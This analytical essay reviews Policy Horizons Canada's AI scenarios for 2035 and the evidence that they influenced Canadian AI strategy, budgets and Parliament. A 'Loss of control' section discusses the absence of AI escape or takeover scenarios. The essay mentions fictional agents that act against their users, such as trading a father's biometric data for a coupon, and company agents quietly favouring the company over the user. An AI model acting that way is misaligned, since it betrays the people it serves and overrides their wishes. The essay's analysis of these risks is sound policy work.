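In "AI everywhere all at once", AI is present throughout homes, workplaces and public spaces, privacy is mostly unattainable, and data centres strain energy and water supplies. One artifact is a school's web page for parents, which reports that an 11-year-old fidgets 32.7% more than his peers and has just taken a 14-minute bathroom break. Another shows a train station through a traveller's smart glasses on February 19, 2035, as one assistant warns her about cameras and another advertises jeans. The implications include privacy becoming a luxury that people pay for, and AI companies' agents quietly favouring the company over the user.

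In "Wired for connection", people let AI agents manage their social lives and treat them as friends, therapists or lovers. In one story, a woman approaches a man in a pub without having her agent introduce her, and his agent sends a rejection that criticizes her for this. Social skills could weaken and marriage rates fall, though people with language barriers might find life easier.

In the scenario "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions have rushed to adopt unreliable AI and nobody can establish who is responsible for the harm. In a letter dated January 14, 2035, a car insurer tells a man in Medicine Hat, Alberta, that it will refund him $8,634.74. From 2025 to 2033 the company had used biometric data, social relationships and a faulty AI system to set premiums. In a comic, landlords' software rejects a tenant 22 times, apparently because her brother visits at night to look after her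 son. The scenario applies the insights on bias and predictive optimization to everyday life, and the staff warn again that complaints and lawsuits could use up the savings.

The fourth, "Automation's ripples and riptides", is about work.

The four scenarios are largely compatible. A Canadian in 2035 could have the commute from the first, the friendships from the second, the landlord from the third and the job from the fourth. Planners usually want scenarios to differ on the most important uncertainties, so they can see whether a plan works in each. But AI is widespread in all four, so widespread adoption is in effect a forecast. No scenario has AI far outperforming people at most intellectual work, or disappointing so badly that most users give it up.

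### Automation's ripples and riptides

In this scenario, AI has changed most jobs without fully automating them. It lowers the cost of starting a business and lets firms grow without hiring, as the staff had argued in 2019. AI and robots also push down wages and make jobs harder to find. Adoption goes "2 steps forward, 1 step back". Some organizations drop AI after a scandal, some keep bad systems because they have already paid for them, and some rehire the people they laid off.

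A comic illustrates the rehiring. Rain phones Makenna and asks her to come back to the company, which dismissed her before introducing an AI system that has turned out to be "a total mess". Makenna declines, because AI has made her own business idea viable. When the report appeared, a similar reversal had already happened at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In August 2025 the bank reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, and admitted that the roles were not redundant.

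Work also becomes duller in the scenario. AI agents assign tasks and deal with clients, while employees check what the AI produces. In another comic, a man sits on his couch near midnight with a few hundred cases still to review, because customers have complained about the AI's mistakes. His employer expects him to be as fast as the machine. Policy Horizons staff think such jobs could make critical thinking more valuable to employers, but also cause burnout.

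Policy Horizons Canada also argues that if these reviewers must check every output, the system is only as fast as they are. This is right, but the gain can still be large. If a case takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes to check, a reviewer can finish three times as many cases with AI. Making the AI's work easier to check will raise that number, but making the AI faster won't. Chen and Stratton found that code review had become the bottleneck for firms using coding agents, which fits this part of the scenario.

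The evidence on jobs is less dramatic than the scenario. Of the Canadian businesses that integrated AI in 2025, 89.4% reported no related change in employment, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?*. About 70% of the firms planning to adopt AI expected no change. These are shares of businesses, not workers, so changes at a few large employers could still matter a great deal. Unchanged employment is also compatible with much of the scenario, in which people keep their jobs but like them less.

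### Loss of control

Neither the ten insights of February 2025 nor the four scenarios describe loss of control. Extinction comes up once in the ten insights, in the one about trust, where Policy Horizons Canada lists narratives of AI as an "extinction-level threat" among the things that could make people distrust it. The endnote cites a *Time* article about a US-government-funded report that warned of such a threat. The staff treated the warning as an influence on public opinion and did not discuss whether it might be correct.

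The twelfth and thirteenth insights come closer. In the twelfth, Policy Horizons Canada acknowledges that neural networks are hard to understand and control, and that nobody can currently know whether a model's explanation of a decision matches how it made that decision. But the organization is concerned about harmful content and decisions that take race or gender into account. The thirteenth covers unauthorized actions by AI agents, which the organization treats as errors that someone has to take responsibility for.

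Two comics in the third scenario show agents acting against their users' wishes. One agent trades a father's biometric data for a pizza coupon, and another blocks a student's friend after hearing the student complain about her. Both users find out, and neither agent resists correction. No scenario includes an agent that hides what it has done, or one that controls something more important than a phone.

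The scenarios also leave out AI that automates AI research. If AI could do most of the work of improving AI, progress might become much faster, leaving departments less time to adapt. The omission is surprising because the cover of the 2025 report carries a warning that technology could outpace decision makers.

In October 2023 the British Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable and how safe AI becomes, among other uncertainties, whereas the Canadian scenarios differ mainly in the part of life they examine. In the first British scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable open models in the late 2020s, and a mix of misuse and accidents does serious harm. At the other extreme is "AI Disappoints". The office also wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that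 people failed to control.

There is a reasonable case for the Canadian focus. Federal departments decide on benefits and visas and buy software, so they can prevent many of the harms in these reports, while the companies building the most advanced models are mostly foreign. The harms are also well documented, as the Dutch scandal shows. They matter more if the government succeeds in spreading AI, as it intends to under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice* criticizes adopting AI indiscriminately and accepting real harms now in exchange for speculative benefits later.

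Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are two of the experts the staff thank. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and think the greatest scope for reducing risk is in how people deploy it. They also helped develop the concept of predictive optimization that the fifth insight is based on.

Other parts of government were looking at different risks, so the gap in Policy Horizons' reports does not necessarily mean that the federal government overlooked them. The AI Governance Tracker lists a workshop on scenarios for AI and national security that the Privy Council Office held with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

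But a foresight office exists partly to examine possibilities that other departments have no reason to plan for. Policy Horizons' manual tells teams to frame a topic broadly. Its scenarios carry no probabilities, so the staff could have included loss of control without implying that it was likely. In 2024 they had asked officials to consider a world war and a civil war in the United States on the same terms. Tessari L'Allié (2025), in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, argues that the time governments have to prepare for smarter-than-human AI depends on how many breakthroughs it still requires and whether progress continues at its current pace. Officials cannot settle either question, but they could ask which of their plans would fail if they had little time.

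Omitting the possibility that AI becomes far more capable and harder to control is less defensible in the scenarios than in the insights. A short list of insights has to leave things out, and these ten cover matters departments can act on. But the four scenarios overlap so much that the staff could have merged two of them and used the space for a scenario about this possibility.

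## Evidence of influence on Canadian policy

A gap in the scenarios matters more if people in government use them. Evidence of use can be ranked from weakest to strongest: a route by which the work reaches policymakers, a citation in a policy document, and a decision that changed because of the work. Policy Horizons Canada has many routes to policymakers. However, the AI documents where one would most expect citations of its work don't contain them, and a changed decision is even harder to find.

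### Channels

Policy Horizons' most direct channel of influence is the committee of deputy ministers that steers it. The organization already had contact with deputy ministers when it was called the Policy Research Initiative. In 2008 the Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the federal public service, asked it to run Canada@150, which trained 150 new public servants in scanning and foresight. Canada@150 also brought extensive contact with deputy ministers, according to the UK Government's case studies of foresight. Policy Horizons trained hundreds of public servants between 2011 and 2021. It still trains them, and it has published a framework of the skills that foresight requires, for assessing their proficiency (Policy Horizons Canada, 2024).

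Canada Beyond 150, a training program that ran in 2017 and 2018, taught Policy Horizons' methods alongside design thinking, mostly online (Policy Options, *Policy thinking beyond Canada's 150th*, 2017). The OECD's *Canada Beyond 150* makes the boldest claim for the program, that its lessons and methods would "directly inform" the analysis for a medium-term policy planning cycle the federal government was starting. The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees, had also committed to explore similar exercises. Both statements describe plans. If the planners did adopt the methods, that could matter more than any single report, but only the planning documents could show whether they did.

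Foresight could plausibly spread through people trained in it, but this influence is hard to trace. A graduate might question a weak assumption in a briefing note five years after the course, with no record linking the two.

Policy Horizons also works for particular clients. It prepared *The Next Generation of Emerging Global Challenges* (2018) for the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which funds university research. The study is listed in Inter-American Dialogue's *Government of Canada*. It is more likely to have changed a decision than a report written for a general audience, because a funding council can turn a list of challenges directly into grant topics. Comparing the study with the council's later calls for proposals could help show whether it did.

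If a federal AI policy shows signs of scenario thinking, Policy Horizons is only one of several possible sources, because other parts of government also produce foresight. The Privy Council Office held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation on scenarios for AI and national security, which was much closer to the cabinet than most of Policy Horizons' work. *Canada's emerging foresight landscape* describes newer foresight initiatives at Global Affairs Canada, the Standards Council of Canada and the Canadian Forest Service.

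SGI, an international comparison of how well governments work, finds little strategic foresight in Canada's government as a whole. Its assessors think that electoral cycles guide many decisions, and they note that neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the Privy Council Office has an official unit for medium- and long-term scenarios.

### What departments pay

Policy Horizons has a core budget of $3.78 million a year, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), which prepared the minister for questions in Parliament. ESDC had recently been adding $1.5 million in temporary money, which it could not keep providing. It was also asking Parliament to approve a transfer of $0.5 million from other federal organizations. According to the note's background section, several departments had decided to support Policy Horizons. The space for the minister's suggested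 answer only repeats the question.

The Western Standard, a conservative news site, later reported a 6% increase in the budget, citing the Ottawa news service Blacklock's Reporter. It listed transfers of $150,000 from the Communications Security Establishment and $65,000 from the research council. Together these equal 5.7% of the core budget, so they probably account for the reported increase. If ESDC's temporary money had ended by then, Policy Horizons had less to spend than before.

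A transfer of funds is better evidence of influence than attendance at a workshop, because the department could have spent the money elsewhere. It still shows only that officials value the work, and these sums are small. The head of the Communications Security Establishment also sits on the steering committee, so the agency's payment may partly reflect an existing relationship.

Policy Horizons has such a small budget that it would not need much influence to be worth its cost. The national AI strategy commits $500 million to a regional program for AI adoption and commercialization. If foresight made that spending 1% more effective, the $5 million gain would exceed Policy Horizons' annual core budget.

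### The two AI strategies

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada does not mention Policy Horizons in *AI for All*, the national strategy it published in June 2026. The minister credits more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts. The strategy cites evidence from Statistics Canada, the OECD, and a study of trust by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, among other sources.

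The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, which covers the government's own use of AI, does not mention Policy Horizons either. Nor does the update on the strategy's first year, although it describes several AI projects at ESDC, the department that Policy Horizons is part of.

Some ideas overlap. The third insight in the 2025 report was that lack of trust could slow the adoption of AI, and the national strategy is based on the claim that trust makes adoption possible. But the department supports that claim with the KPMG study, which ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and its officials could easily have noticed the problem without a foresight report.

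Between May and October 2024, the Treasury Board Secretariat consulted the public and outside groups on the public service strategy. Participants opposed using AI to make decisions on criminal cases, hiring or eligibility for social services, because of the risk of bias and the need for explanations. Policy Horizons' insight on predictive optimization is similar, but it came out in February 2025, so participants could not have borrowed from the published version. Both probably drew on the same public debate.

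The lack of citations doesn't prove that nobody read the insights, since an official who found them useful would have had no particular reason to credit them in a strategy written for the public.

### Testing the adoption target

The national strategy's targets show what using the scenarios would involve. The department wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It also cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year before any effect from the strategy.

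Policy Horizons' scenario about work, published four months earlier, gives reasons to doubt that AI will solve Canada's labour productivity problem, such as organizations dropping AI and employees having to check its output. It also casts doubt on the jobs target, because firms can grow without hiring.

An official who took this seriously would probably start with how the department measures success. The strategy's aim is that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools", which, read literally, includes a firm that tried a chatbot and gave it up. The number of firms still using AI after two years would be a safer measure, and output per hour safer still. The jobs figure appears in one place as "up to" 250,000 and in another as "over" 250,000, and the department does not explain whether it subtracts jobs that AI eliminates.

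About 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to do so by mid-2026. Getting from there to 60% in eight years would require an increase of almost 6 percentage points a year, more than twice the rise planned for the year to mid-2026. This is possible, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start, but the plan does not allow for the setbacks in the scenario.

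According to Statistics Canada, 78% of businesses that don't use AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The department calls this "a translation problem", meaning that these firms are still waiting for practical applications that suit them. This is the most doubtful assumption, because some of the firms may be right that AI wouldn't benefit them. The last step of Policy Horizons' method is meant to catch assumptions like this.

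The national strategy does not set out what the government would do if AI adoption stalled at 30%, or if productivity grew only at the bottom of the forecast range. Officials may have checked the plan against such cases internally. A national strategy is partly an attempt to persuade, so they had reasons to leave doubts out. The department promises to track AI's effects on the labour market and to keep updating the plan.

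### Parliament

In 2023, the House of Commons committee responsible for social development and skills studied AI's effects on workers. It heard 21 witnesses and published *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour Force* (2024). The committee called on ESDC to act in three of its eight recommendations but did not mention Policy Horizons in any of them.

Witnesses told the committee that the government needed a better way to hear from experts on emerging AI issues. In response, the committee recommended that the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence broaden its membership and look into protection for workers and gaps in research. It directed this recommendation to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, although Policy Horizons, at ESDC, already interviewed experts on emerging issues regularly. Either the members did not know about these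 interviews or they did not think they met the need.

In 2024, Brad Redekopp, a Conservative MP, submitted written questions in the House of Commons about *Disruptions on the Horizon*. He asked who had contributed to the report, what it had cost and whether the government had drawn lessons from it. According to the government's answer of September 2024, printed in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #336 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*, three analysts spent about 11 months on the work, including presenting the results across government in workshops and "Futures Week" sessions. Survey software and design cost $10,656. The government said it had not yet conducted a lessons-learned exercise because the report had only been published on May 7. Redekopp did not ask whether any department had changed a plan because of the report, and the government's answer gave no example.

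The answer also gives details of the survey that the report left out. Policy Horizons sent it to about 2,000 people in its network, and 491 replied. The survey was itself a channel of influence, because 258 of the respondents were federal employees who had to think about 35 disruptions, including AI, to answer it. The "perfect storm" argument would have needed an instruction to rate each disruption as if the others would not happen, but the published questions contain none.

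### Press and political reception

Carol Hughes, a New Democratic MP, praised the disruptions report as a "fascinating thought experiment" in a column for her constituents, the NDP's *Disruptions on the Horizons Report Gives Us a Guide* (2024). Policy Horizons wants people to read the report in much the same way.

Critical outlets have tended to treat possibilities as predictions. The Western Standard says Policy Horizons is known for "grim predictions of social, economic and political collapse". Its main example is a scenario of Canada in 2040 in which people are so poor that they hunt, fish and forage on public land. The article calls this a forecast, but also quotes Policy Horizons' statement that the scenario is plausible and neither desired nor preferred.

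In 2023 the news site True North covered the generative AI brief under the headline *AI spurs "hatred against political leaders," threatens green transition*. The brief had said that cheap production tools "could" lead to films expressing hatred against political leaders, immigrants or women. The headline changed "could" to "spurs" and left out immigrants and women, which made the government look worried about its own reputation. The full sentence appears further down in the article.

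The headline of *Significant Concerns*, a blog post by the security company TAL Global, places an American civil war in Canada's "Strategic Preparedness Plan". The civil war is actually one of 35 disruptions in a list, not part of a plan. Like the other two, the post includes a qualification after its opening, explaining that the disruptions are not guaranteed to happen.

Policy Horizons states in its disclaimers that its futures are plausible, are not forecasts, and do not necessarily represent the government's views. That is a fair answer to the Western Standard's treatment of the 2040 scenario, but it is less convincing for the disruptions report, which in effect makes forecasts.

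The coverage shows that the work attracts attention, but not that it influences policy. That attention may even make citations less likely, since a minister has little to gain from naming a source that critics associate with collapse.

### Influence without recommendations

Policy Horizons chooses not to recommend policies, so its influence cannot be measured by how many recommendations the government accepted. Its work may also succeed without changing a decision. A department might test a plan against four scenarios, find that it holds up and proceed with better grounds for confidence. Where officials did change course, the reasons may be in confidential advice to cabinet.

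These difficulties are real, and other foresight units face them too. *Canada's emerging foresight landscape* lists measuring outcomes in policy making, as opposed to output, among the challenges facing the new federal initiatives. But these difficulties are not evidence that Policy Horizons Canada has influenced policy. The organization says its purpose is to enable "robust and resilient policies", so at least some of its effects should be visible to the people who write them.

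The two AI strategies, the budget note and the answer to Parliament do not identify any decision that changed because of Policy Horizons' work. The budget note says the organization "provides value across the Government of Canada" but gives no example, although one would have helped the minister justify the transfer.

Policy Horizons could collect better evidence at little expense. Each study already ends with a revised list of assumptions. A year later, Policy Horizons could ask the departments that attended its workshops or transferred money to it which of the old assumptions they had dropped from their plans, and what they had done differently as a result. It could publish the answers without revealing advice to cabinet by describing the assumptions and leaving out the decisions. The departments would probably rate the work generously, so a few specific assumptions that they could show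 they had abandoned would be better evidence than a high satisfaction score.
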